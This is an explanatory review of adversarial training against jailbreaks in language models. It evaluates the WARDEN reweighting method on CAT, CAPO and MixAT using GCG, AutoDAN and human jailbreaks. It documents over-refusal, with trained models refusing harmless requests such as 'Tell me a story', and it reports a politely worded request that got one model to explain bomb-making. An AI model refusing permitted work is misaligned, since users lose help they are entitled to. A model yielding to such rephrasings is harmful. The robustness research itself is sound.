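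WARDEN had less room to improve on CAT, because three of the four attacks rarely succeeded against CAT alone. CAT's average attack success rate is therefore mostly GCG's rate divided by four. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN-L lowered the average from 10.0% to 5.6%, almost entirely because GCG succeeded on seven requests instead of 13. The differences with MixAT are even smaller. On Llama-3, WARDEN-L lowered the average from 3.13% to 1.25% because GCG succeeded on two requests instead of five. On Zephyr, the average fell from 1.25% to zero, and part of that drop came from a single direct request.

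The largest loss of usefulness also came with CAPO. On Zephyr, the model trained with plain CAPO answered 39 of the 40 harmless queries, compared with 22 when trained with WARDEN-L and 19 with WARDEN-O. On Llama-3, CAT with WARDEN-L stopped every attack in the test, but the model answered 26 harmless queries, compared with 40 for the retrained CAT model. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Llama-3 result as the main exception to a good trade-off, but the larger loss on Zephyr appears only in their table.

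CAPO with WARDEN made the Zephyr model refuse much more often, but it had no such effect on Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B. The lack of ordinary conversations in CAPO's training data therefore does not fully explain Zephyr's refusals. On Llama-2, both variants raised the number of harmless queries answered from 34 to 39, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero. The number also rose for CAT on Zephyr (from 36 to 40 with one variant and 39 with the other) and for MixAT on Llama-3 (from 36 to 40). In the other eight comparisons, it changed by at most two.

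The losses barely show up in the knowledge tests. On Llama-3, the share of harmless queries answered fell by 35 points, while the knowledge average fell by 0.2. On Zephyr with WARDEN-O, the two fell by 50 and 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues' utility score averages the harmless queries with the three knowledge tests, so in the Zephyr case it fell by only 14 points.

### Why knowledge tests miss refusals

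Xhonneux and colleagues wrote the harmless queries after noticing that the usual tests of usefulness can miss a model that refuses too much. Developers train chat models on text in a format called the chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Safety tests use the template because real users' requests arrive in it. MMLU and ARC normally leave it out, and a model that refuses nearly everything in a chat can behave quite differently without it. ARC also compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model has no opportunity to refuse.

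The Zephyr model trained with R2D2 became less useful in a way that its MMLU score did not reflect. It scored 61.7%, slightly above the 60.3% of ordinary Zephyr, but in a chat it refused the request "Tell me a story". It answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same polite wording also got it to explain how to build a bomb. The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, and the model seems to have learned to refuse commands.

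Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote all 40 harmless queries as commands, gave them to the models in the chat template and checked the answers by hand. The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of the queries. Of 5,700 MMLU questions, also asked in the chat template, the R2D2 model refused 308, Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, and the untreated model refused none. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they used the chat template for MMLU and ARC.

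### Harder tests of usefulness

Nearly all the harmless queries are obviously innocent, so a model can answer them and still refuse many reasonable requests. XSTest contains 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to stab a balloon. Dékány and colleagues found that the released CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of the harmless queries but only 50.8% of XSTest, compared with 98.8% for the model without adversarial training. Llama-3 trained with MixAT answered 85% of the harmless queries and 40% of XSTest.

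Zhang and colleagues did not run XSTest. The base methods already cause a great deal of over-refusal that the 40 queries don't detect, and WARDEN could have reduced or increased it. *CHASE* (2026), another study of adversarial training, suggests that such refusals are likely to involve fiction, role play and games, which many jailbreaks also use. Its model refused harmless requests of these kinds.

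WARDEN's evaluation also doesn't measure the quality of longer answers. Dékány and colleagues did so with MT-Bench, in which a second language model grades open-ended answers. Llama-3's score fell from 73.3 without adversarial training to 65.7 with CAT and 55.6 with MixAT, although its MMLU score fell by less than three points with either method. WARDEN's high utility scores on Llama-3 may therefore overstate how good the model's answers are.

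A larger test would also detect smaller changes. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a different kind of defence raised a Qwen model's refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts from 9.6% to 19.6%, with a p-value of 0.0015. The same 10-point change on 40 queries, from 40 answered to 36, gives a p-value of about 0.12.

That study also provides a rough benchmark for the trade-off between robustness and refusal. On the Qwen model, the defence lowered attack success by 2.9 points for each point of extra refusal. CAPO with WARDEN-O on Zephyr lowered it by 0.2 points per point of extra refusal, even though the harmless queries in its evaluation are much easier to recognise as safe.

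### How much could be chance?

In a test of 40 requests, each request is worth 2.5 percentage points, so many of the differences in the table come from a handful of requests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that safety tests of this size are too small for reliable comparisons. Four of the five researchers behind CAT co-wrote the paper, which lists their own 40-request test as an example. It recommends reporting uncertainty, which neither Zhang and colleagues nor the original CAT study did.

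The published rates are enough for approximate 95% intervals. The width depends on whether the four attacks tend to succeed on the same requests. If they do, the four rates repeat much of the same information and the average is less certain. The table gives both extremes:

| Comparison | Change in average ASR (points) | Interval if the attacks are unrelated | Interval if they succeed on the same requests |
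|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Mistral, WARDEN-O | −23.5 | −33 to −14 | −43 to −4 |
| CAPO, Zephyr, WARDEN-O | −10.5 | −19 to −2 | −27 to +6 |
| CAPO, Mistral, WARDEN-L | −5.5 | −16 to +5 | −27 to +16 |
| CAT, Mistral, WARDEN-L | −4.4 | −10 to +1 | −16 to +7 |
| CAT, Zephyr, WARDEN-L | −3.6 | −8 to +1 | −14 to +6 |

Only the first of these gains is clearly larger than the sampling error. The intervals are calculated as if the two models had received different requests. Both received the same 40, so comparing them request by request would probably be more precise, but Zhang and colleagues don't publish results for individual requests.

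The two large losses of usefulness are statistically clearer than most of the gains in robustness. For CAPO with WARDEN-O on Zephyr, the share of harmless queries answered fell by between 32 and 65 points (95% interval). For CAT with WARDEN-L on Llama-3, the interval is 19 to 50 points. The loss of one or two answers on Mistral-7B could easily be due to chance.

The human-jailbreak column also looks inconsistent. Rates such as 0.5% and 8.5% require at least 200 prompts, perhaps five jailbreaks per request, but every rate for the untreated models and for plain CAT and MixAT is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with one result per request. Zhang and colleagues state that they used the same protocol throughout, so this may be a coincidence, though an unlikely one. If they did score some baselines differently, that would change the averages in the CAT comparisons by at most half a point.

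### Two runs of the same method

The intervals above reflect only uncertainty from the choice of requests. Retraining the model or rerunning the attacks can also change the result, but Zhang and colleagues report only one result per configuration and no repeated seeds.

The paper's table includes two versions of plain CAT for three of the models, and these differ from each other about as much as CAT and WARDEN do. On Llama-3, attacks succeeded 1.25% of the time against the released version and 6.25% against the retrained one. The rate for WARDEN-O was 4.5%, which is better than the retrained version but worse than the released one. WARDEN-O also falls between the two plain versions on Zephyr.

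In 160 attempts across all four models, GCG succeeded 44 times against the retrained CAT models, 30 times against WARDEN-O and 21 times against WARDEN-L. Using the released CAT models where they exist lowers CAT's total to 32, which reduces WARDEN-O's advantage to 2 and WARDEN-L's to 11. The released models may differ from both the retrained models and the WARDEN models in settings or software, as well as by chance. These possible differences matter most for MixAT, where Zhang and colleagues compared WARDEN only with released models.

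The same caution applies to WARDEN's losses in usefulness. When Dékány and colleagues trained plain CAT on Llama-3, their model answered 65% of the harmless queries, the same share as CAT with WARDEN-L, so WARDEN may not have caused the loss. An unusually strict training run could explain both the refusals and the perfect score against attacks.

Dékány and colleagues also measured how much the results varied between runs. They trained MixAT on Zephyr with three random seeds, and GCG's success rate ranged from 7.5% to 12.5%. The share of harmless queries answered barely changed, but the share of XSTest prompts answered ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%. They then ran the attacks three times against a single CAT model. GCG succeeded on 5% to 7.5% of requests and AutoDAN on 2.5% each time, while PAIR's success rate ranged from 5% to 42.5%.

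WARDEN's evaluation used GCG and AutoDAN, the steadier attacks in that test, but not PAIR. However, Dékány and colleagues found that results vary most for models with intermediate attack success rates. The CAPO models, where WARDEN's gains are largest, are in that range.

### How strong were the baselines?

Zhang and colleagues chose WARDEN's settings separately for each model and base method, but left the base methods at their original settings. In the main experiments, WARDEN's KL radius ranges from 0.05 to 0.8 and its soft penalty from 0.053 to 0.5. The researchers say they chose WARDEN's settings using validation data, not test data. This prevents them from picking a setting because it was lucky on the test, but they could still have picked one because its training run happened to produce a better model.

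This weakens the best argument for the smaller gains, which is their consistency. WARDEN-L was the only variant tried with all nine combinations of model and base method. It lowered the average attack success rate in eight of them, and in the ninth the rate was already zero. If WARDEN had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, the probability of eight improvements out of eight would be 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried, but if they tried five each time and picked the best run, it would beat a single baseline run five times out of six by luck alone. The probability of eight improvements would then be 23%.

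The plain CAPO model on Mistral-7B, which answered 27 of 40 harmful requests without any attack, may also have been badly tuned. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAPO's robustness depends strongly on β and on the perturbation budget, but they list CAPO settings only for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, two smaller models that are not in WARDEN's experiment. Their appendix gives the value of β for Mistral-7B as "X", apparently a placeholder that was never filled in. If the baseline was badly tuned, part of WARDEN's largest gain could come from correcting poor settings, and better tuning of plain CAPO might achieve the same.

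Plain CAT is also a better choice than CAPO with WARDEN on both models where WARDEN improved CAPO. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded 10% of the time against plain CAT and 20.6% of the time against CAPO with WARDEN-O. The CAPO model also still answered 13 of the 40 harmful requests when asked directly, and the CAT model was at least as useful. On Zephyr, both versions of plain CAT were more robust than CAPO with WARDEN-O and answered about twice as many harmless queries. These results are consistent with the claim that WARDEN improves a given base method, but a developer choosing among the tested models would have no reason to pick the ones it improved most.

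The combinations a developer might choose are CAT with WARDEN-L and MixAT with WARDEN-L. The MixAT combination does well on every measure that Zhang and colleagues report, and both models get the maximum score on the harmless queries. But the evidence that robustness improved is only a few requests on each model.

### Different papers, different rates

The same models get very different scores in different papers. GCG succeeded on 47.5% of requests against untreated Llama-3 in Dékány and colleagues' test and on 10% in Zhang and colleagues'. Against MixAT on Zephyr, Dékány and colleagues reported rates of 12.5% to 17.5%, while Zhang and colleagues reported zero. For CAT on Llama-2, Zhang and colleagues reported the higher rate, 30% compared with 5% in Xhonneux and colleagues' test.

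Small implementation details can produce gaps of this size. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable versions of the chat template, system message, number format and rules for permitted tokens, and the success rate ranged from 47% to 85%. Comparisons within Zhang and colleagues' table are still fair if they tested every model the same way. But their version of the test left little room for improvement on Llama-3, where the original model's average of 5% was already lower than the retrained CAT model's.

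Measured robustness also depends on the judge, and Zhang and colleagues don't name theirs. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested GCG on Llama-2-7B with 50 requests. It succeeded on 34% when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, 18% when a language model graded the answers against written criteria, and 4% when a trained classifier judged them. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found that the gap between them depended on which model had written the answers, even among four models derived from Mistral-7B. A judge's scores could therefore be biased towards one fine-tuned version of a model over another.

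Changing the judge can even nearly eliminate a difference as large as WARDEN's biggest gain. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first used a judge that looked for refusal phrases, and found attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. That judge missed many refusals because they contained curly apostrophes. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

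Niloy and Rahaman tested two of the models in WARDEN's experiment, but only the original versions, without adversarial training. No independent replication of WARDEN or test of it on larger models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Model size alone would not prevent such tests, since Dékány and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using both CAT and MixAT, at an estimated cost of $113 for CAT and $53 for MixAT.

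## How strongly should the hardest samples count?

Weighting the hardest prompts more heavily gives the model more training on the prompts where it fails. But each update then depends on fewer prompts, which makes it noisier, and the easier prompts get less training even if they still need some.

Putting more weight on the hardest samples also pushes the model further toward refusing. The correct answer to every adversarial example is a refusal, and the highest losses tend to fall on the requests the model is most inclined to answer. It may be right to answer some of those requests.

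### How much weight can one prompt get?

The KL radius r sets the limit. Take a batch of 64 harmful prompts, as in CAPO, and give one prompt the weight w. Splitting the remaining weight equally among the other 63 uses the least divergence, so it leaves the most room for w. The KL divergence from equal weights is then

$$w\log(64w)+(1-w)\log\frac{64(1-w)}{63}.$$

With equal weights, w is 1/64, or 1.6%, and the divergence is zero. At w = 0.097, the first term is 0.097 × log 6.21, or 0.177, and the second is 0.903 × log 0.917, or −0.078. The sum is 0.099, just inside a radius of 0.1. A single prompt's share of the weight can therefore rise from 1.6% to at most about 9.7%.

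The same calculation gives the limits for other radii. The third column shows the effective number of prompts, 1/Σw_i², when one prompt has the largest share the radius allows. The weighted average is then about as noisy as an equal average over that many prompts.

| Radius r | Largest share, batch of 64 | Effective number of prompts, out of 64 | Largest share, batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 64 | 12.5% |
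| 0.05 | 6.9% | 54 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | 45 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 23 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 14 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 8 | 67% |

When solving for λ at each step with CAT, Zhang and colleagues used a radius of 0.05 on Mistral-7B and 0.5 on both Llama models. CAT has about eight harmful prompts per batch, so with the larger radius, one prompt can receive more than half of the adversarial weight.

The radius offers some protection against a single extreme loss. Suppose 63 prompts have equal losses and one has a higher loss. With r = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, solving for λ gives that prompt 9.7% of the weight whether its loss is higher by 1 or by 100. With λ fixed at 5, the prompt gets 1.9% of the weight if the gap is 1 and nearly all of it if the gap is 100.

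In CAPO, however, a prompt's influence can be much larger than its weight. The loss is the squared distance from a target margin, so its slope is steeper for prompts further from the target. If 63 prompts each have a loss of 4 and one has a loss of 64, the slopes are 4 and 16. Under plain averaging, the hard prompt contributes 6% of the weighted sum of the slopes. With r = 0.1, it contributes 30%, and the sum grows by 23%.

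### The ablations on Mistral-7B

Zhang and colleagues varied the radius and the treatment of λ for CAPO on Mistral-7B, the combination with the largest gain in their main results. With λ solved at each step, the average attack success rate fell as the radius increased, reached its lowest point near r = 0.1, and then rose. Utility stayed roughly flat. They suggest that a large radius overemphasises a few high-loss samples and makes training less effective.

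This is plausible, since the table above shows that an update at r = 0.5 can be as noisy as one based on 14 prompts. But each radius has only one result, so the dip could also be due to chance. The flat utility may also be specific to Mistral-7B, since Zephyr-7B refused many harmless queries at the same radius.

The treatment of λ made a large difference:

| CAPO on Mistral-7B | Average attack success rate |
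|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.1% |
| λ fixed at 5 | 53.6% |
| λ learned, starting at 5 | 36.9% |
| λ solved at each step | 20.6% |

The fixed version did worse than no reweighting, so giving hard prompts more weight doesn't help by itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strength of the weighting has to adapt to each batch. They point out that the solved λ falls rapidly during training, which makes the weighting sharper, while the learned λ changes only gradually.

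The solved λ falls during training because the losses move closer together, not because the weights become more uneven. As long as the radius is the binding limit, the solved weights have a KL divergence of exactly r, whatever the value of λ. In the small-radius approximation given earlier, the temperature λ at r = 0.1 is about 2.2 standard deviations of the losses, so it shrinks as their spread does.

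This suggests why a fixed λ might do badly. With r = 0.1, a λ of 5 matches the solved value only when the losses have a standard deviation of about 2.3. CAPO's losses can differ by tens early in training, so with λ fixed at 5, training may start with nearly all the weight on one prompt per batch and end with nearly equal weights. The weights in each batch would confirm this or rule it out, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

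### Did learning λ make a difference?

If a fixed λ of 5 does badly for that reason, a learned λ that starts at 5 should do about as badly, because it can hardly change. As calculated earlier, plain gradient steps with this run's settings can lower λ by less than 0.04 in the 360 steps that Xhonneux and colleagues list for CAPO. They don't give a separate step count for Mistral-7B, but λ would need at least 10,000 steps to fall by 1.

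The choice of optimiser matters more. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode updates λ with a plain gradient step. If the code instead uses AdamW, as the base method does for the model's parameters, λ could fall by about 0.36, or by about half that if its learning rate follows the base method's cosine schedule, which lowers the rate over time. Even a fall of 0.36 would have only a modest effect. For two prompts whose losses differ by 10, it would raise the ratio of their weights from about 7.1 to 8.2.

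Plain steps could raise the temperature λ further than they could lower it, but only if one prompt held nearly all the weight in every batch. That prompt would still dominate at the higher temperature.

The published settings therefore imply that the learned and fixed runs minimised almost the same loss, although Zhang and colleagues do not report this. Yet the two results differ by 16.7 points, or about 27 successful attacks out of 160.

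One explanation is that results vary this much from run to run. The main results include another run with a learned λ starting at 5, which had an attack success rate of 38.6%. If all three runs were separate and nearly equivalent, their spread gives an estimate of this variation. They average 43.0%, close to the 44.1% of plain averaging, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The solved version is 22 points below that average, but because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, a t-test on the difference gives a p-value of about 0.17. The largest gain in the WARDEN experiment could then be partly luck.

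The other explanation is an unreported difference in the code or settings. In the main results, for example, the soft penalty κ was 0.3 for the learned run and 0.1 for the solved one. Zhang and colleagues also tried other fixed values of λ, and the fixed runs did worst, which would be an odd coincidence if they differed from the learned runs only by chance. Under either explanation, the ablation is weak evidence that slowly learning λ helps. The case for solving for λ is stronger because the solved λ can differ greatly from 5, but it still needs repeated runs.

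### When the hardest samples are bad samples

Reweighting can also do harm if the highest losses come from bad data. If 5% of the prompts are bad and have the highest losses, a radius of 0.1 can give them about 17% of the weight.

Harmless requests mislabeled as harmful may gain influence as training proceeds. Training fixes ordinary failures, so the losses on those prompts fall. A mislabeled request is harder to fix because CAT's utility loss keeps training the model to answer requests like it. Its loss may stay near the top of the batch, and WARDEN would then give it extra weight each time it appears. A perturbed prompt that no text could produce causes a different problem, because it takes weight away from attacks that someone could carry out.

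The clearest tests of this weakness come from ordinary classification. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and compared plain averaging with two distributionally robust losses, CVaR and the chi-square ball. Both robust losses gave lower accuracy than plain averaging, even for the worst-off of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The training losses fell steadily throughout, so the optimiser was working.

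Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time training a model with the average loss and deleting the 200 examples with the highest losses. On the remaining data, the robust losses became accurate and stable. This alone doesn't show that the deleted examples were errors, since the procedure would also delete correct but difficult ones. More convincingly, when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, the average loss did only slightly worse, while both robust losses became much less accurate and less stable.

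### Discarding the extreme tail

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO (Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization), sorts the losses in each batch, discards a small fraction at the top and applies the robust loss to the rest. They also tested it on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows accuracy on the worst-off group, in per cent:

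| Training loss | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO beat the matching robust loss in every comparison, though several of the confidence intervals overlap. It has one more setting to tune, which gives it an advantage when researchers pick the best settings. DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs was 11.5 points with CVaR, 4.0 with CVaR plus DORO, and 0.7 with plain averaging.

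On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-off group peaked when DORO discarded 0.5% of the samples, and fell when it discarded more. Discarding 0.5% would have no effect in WARDEN, because 0.5% of a batch of 64 is less than one prompt. The smallest cut is one prompt, which is 1.6% of a CAPO batch and about 12.5% of the harmful prompts in a CAT batch. To discard only the most extreme prompts, a developer would have to compare losses across many batches.

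Later work has refined the idea:

- You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, study a loss that averages only the samples between two quantiles. For a class of regression models, they prove that small changes in the data distribution lead to only small changes in the fitted model if and only if the largest losses are left out. Leaving out the smallest losses has no bearing on this property.
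- Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, reduce the influence of the extreme losses and then emphasise the hardest of what remains. Their method also handles losses that depend on several samples at once. For separate per-sample losses like WARDEN's, it includes DORO with CVaR as a special case. In their simulations with contaminated data, it trained stably and plain f-divergence reweighting did not.
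- *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a smoother robust criterion.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) observe in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that DORO's guarantees apply to the exact minimiser of its objective, which its batch procedure is not guaranteed to get near. They prove an error bound for their own efficient algorithm, but the algorithm uses a Wasserstein ball instead of reweighting, and the bound covers only models such as linear and logistic regression.

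Discarding the tail has a more basic drawback for jailbreaks, because the discarded prompts may include real attacks on which the model fails, and attackers will still use those. In the running example of four losses, discarding the 2.8 and applying a KL radius of 0.1 to the rest lowers the worst-case loss from 1.50 to about 0.47, but the model remains just as vulnerable to the discarded prompt. A person could check the highest-loss prompts instead. CAPO's training set has only about 1,150 prompts, given 360 steps, batches of 64 and the 20 passes that Xhonneux and colleagues list for two smaller models. Reading them would catch mislabelled requests but not unrealistic perturbations.

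A sample can also be harmful to train on without being an error. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues trained language models with direct preference optimisation, a relative of CAPO's loss. They measured difficulty by training models on one half of the data and recording the losses on the other half. Dropping the most difficult examples raised win rates on a test of general helpfulness by 9–16%. Mislabelling doesn't seem to be the main reason these examples did harm, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help.

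Gao and colleagues suggest that the examples were too difficult for the models. In their tests, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. WARDEN may face the same problem, since it was tested on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But Gao and colleagues measured the average quality of answers, and a model could improve on that measure while remaining vulnerable to a rare jailbreak.

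There may be no general rule for whether to give the hardest samples more weight or less. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) treat the choice as a setting to tune. Their optimistic option is the tilted loss with a negative tilt, which gives hard samples less weight. With the four example losses, changing the tilt from 1 to −1 cuts the hardest prompt's weight from 78% to 3%. In experiments on images and on reward models (models that predict which of two answers people prefer), the best robustness method depended on the task, the measure of success and the validation data.

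### Other controls of the same trade-off

A developer who wants a more robust model can adjust several other settings before changing the sample weights. A larger perturbation budget, for example, makes every prompt harder, but may also produce more perturbations that no text could match.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models using CAPO with different budgets and values of β. They measured robustness by GCG's loss, which is higher when the attack is less successful. In the main text, they report that larger budgets made the models more robust and less useful. The appendix describes the reverse. As the budget rises from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG's loss falls from 14.9 to nearly zero and the MMLU score rises from zero to about 39%. The main text is probably right, since training against a stronger attack should make the model harder to attack. In both accounts, the most robust model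 scored zero on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%, so it had stopped giving usable answers.

The two accounts agree that a smaller β raises CAPO's target margin and so requires a stronger preference for refusing. As β rose from about 0 to 0.5, GCG's loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8, and the MMLU score rose from about 25% to 38%. Both controls can therefore change a model far more than the radius changed Mistral-7B's utility, although the models and measures differ.

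In CAT and MixAT, raising the weight on the utility loss favours ordinary helpfulness over refusal without changing which harmful prompts count most. CAT's cut-offs also limit how strongly training pushes the model to refuse.

These settings interact with the reweighting, so λ needs retuning whenever β changes. In the earlier example of two CAPO prompts with margins of −2 and −6, a temperature of 5 gave the second prompt about 15,000 times the weight of the first at β = 0.25. At β = 0.5, the same temperature gives a ratio of about 3,000.

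The radius is the only one of these controls that moves weight from some harmful prompts to others. It is most useful when a model fails on a few prompts and handles the rest well. If the model is equally weak on all harmful prompts, only a larger budget, a smaller β or a lower utility weight would push it further toward refusing. Zhang and colleagues left the base methods' settings unchanged, so their ablations don't show which control reduces usefulness the least for the same gain in robustness.

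## What happened when similar losses were tried elsewhere?

Researchers had trained other models, mostly image classifiers, with reweighted losses for years before WARDEN. Some found that the weights made little difference to the finished model, and several proved theorems that explain why.

### Is a reweighted loss just another average?

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues studied classifiers trained on the worst reweighting of the data within an f-divergence ball. WARDEN's KL ball is one type of f-divergence ball. They concluded that this training tends to produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

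Their argument starts from the usual way of scoring classifiers, where each prediction is either right or wrong and so has a loss of 0 or 1. An adversary that reweights the samples can raise the average loss only by moving weight from right predictions to wrong ones, and the amount it can move depends only on the share that are wrong. With a KL radius of 0.1, an error rate of 5% becomes a worst-case rate of about 17%, 10% becomes 26%, and 20% becomes 40%. A higher error rate always gives a higher worst-case rate, at least until the worst-case rate reaches 100%, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error.

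The attack success rate is a score of this kind, because each request counts as a success or a failure. A developer choosing between two versions of WARDEN would therefore pick the same one whether they compared worst-case success rates over a KL ball or the plain rates.

The result is less strict for the smoother losses used in training. Hu and colleagues prove, for models with a single numerical output, that any stationary point of reweighted training is also a stationary point of the plain average of a steeper loss, one that rises faster on badly handled samples. For KL weights at a fixed temperature τ, the steeper loss is exp(ℓ_i/τ), because minimising τ log M is the same as minimising M, the plain average of exp(ℓ_i/τ). A common loss for classifiers is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how strongly the model favours the correct label. At τ = 1, its steeper version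 is 1 + e^(−m), which is another standard loss, the exponential loss, plus a constant.

The ordinary loss and the steeper one both lead to the classifier that predicts the most likely label for every input, if data is unlimited and the model can represent any function. Otherwise, the steeper loss can give a different classifier, but Hu and colleagues expect the main difference to be greater sensitivity to outliers.

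One study tested a similar loss with linear models on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. It measured the ordinary error and the error after the worst shift in the proportions of classes or subclasses in 12 comparisons. Reweighting individual samples raised the ordinary error in all 12 and the error after the shift in nine of them.

Reweighting whole groups worked much better. All samples in a group then share one weight, so the adversary can't raise the weight of a few outliers alone. This lowered the error after the shift in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but usually raised the ordinary error. On a dataset of printed capital letters, the error after the worst shift in class proportions fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. WARDEN weights each prompt separately, but safety data could be grouped by type of harm or, with MixAT, by persuasion strategy.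 A mislabelled prompt would then have less influence, because the rest of its group would dilute its loss.

The theorem about unlimited data doesn't fully cover WARDEN, because it assumes that the adversary reweights every sample and that the loss treats all labels alike. When WARDEN is added to CAT, it reweights only the harmful prompts and leaves the utility loss as a plain average. If a borderline request resembles both some harmful prompts and some ordinary conversations, and its adversarial loss is high, WARDEN puts more weight on refusing it but no more on answering it. Reweighting can therefore change the model's behaviour even with unlimited data, and on such requests it moves the model toward over-refusal.

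### Do the weights wear off?

A different objection applies to models with far more parameters than training samples. Such a model can often fit every sample, so it doesn't have to trade one off against another.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of images that the network labelled as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this result. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reached broadly the same conclusion.

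The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Once it separates the two classes, it can keep lowering its loss by making its parameters larger, and each sample's loss then falls roughly like e^(−m), where m is the sample's margin. Multiplying a sample's loss by 256 has about the same effect as lowering its m by log 256, or 5.5, which matters much less when m is 300 than when it is 3. In the limit, the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest samples on either side, regardless of their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this effect formally and extends the analysis to learned weights.

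Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), who had earlier developed DORO, extended the objection to weights that change throughout training, as they do in DRO. Their paper is titled *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, where ERM (empirical risk minimisation) means training on the plain average loss. Their simplest case is a linear model with a squared loss and more parameters than samples. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of these multiples. The parameters can therefore move from their starting point only by a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable point fits every sample, so any weighting that brings all the errors to zero must end there.

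To illustrate this, they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of digits, once each with plain averaging, fixed weights and group DRO, which minimises the worst average loss among predefined groups. All three methods ended at the same parameters. They also proved an approximate version of this result for very wide neural networks, provided each sample's weight settles at a positive value.

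### Regularisation and early stopping

Weights can keep their effect if something stops the model from fitting all its data. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO alone failed on large networks. A network that fits all its training data has a loss near zero on every group, so the worst-group loss leaves nothing to improve, even if the network does badly on new samples from some groups. Adding an unusually strong penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) or stopping training early raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

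Zhai and colleagues accept that regularisation can help, but prove that for wide networks it must be strong enough to prevent a close fit to the training data. If a regularised model trained with a squared loss still reaches a small training loss e, its predictions differ from those of a plainly trained model by at most a constant times √e. In the test with six digits, a penalty strength of 0.1 changed nothing, while a strength of 10 kept the training loss above zero and gave three different models.

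This makes the weights hard to interpret. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a chosen weight then depends on a seemingly unrelated choice, the strength of the regularisation. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of a network during training, didn't restore the weights' effect in their experiments.

Changing the loss is another option. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that falls as a power of m instead of exponentially. A weight of 256 then corresponds to a fixed ratio between values of m rather than a fixed difference, so the weight still matters when m is large.

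### Which assumptions hold for language models?

The language models in WARDEN's experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is clearly enough to fit CAPO's training set of about 1,150 harmful prompts. The other assumptions are less certain.

CAPO's listed settings amount to about 20 epochs of training, which is short. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, and the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 epochs to settle. BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that WARDEN's weights still have some effect when training stops.

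The theorems also assume fixed samples, whereas adversarial training looks for a new perturbation of each prompt at every step. To fit a prompt completely, the model has to handle every perturbation within the budget, which is much harder than fitting one point. The model may still come close to fitting every prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the losses within a batch became more similar during training, as they would if the model were fitting every example.

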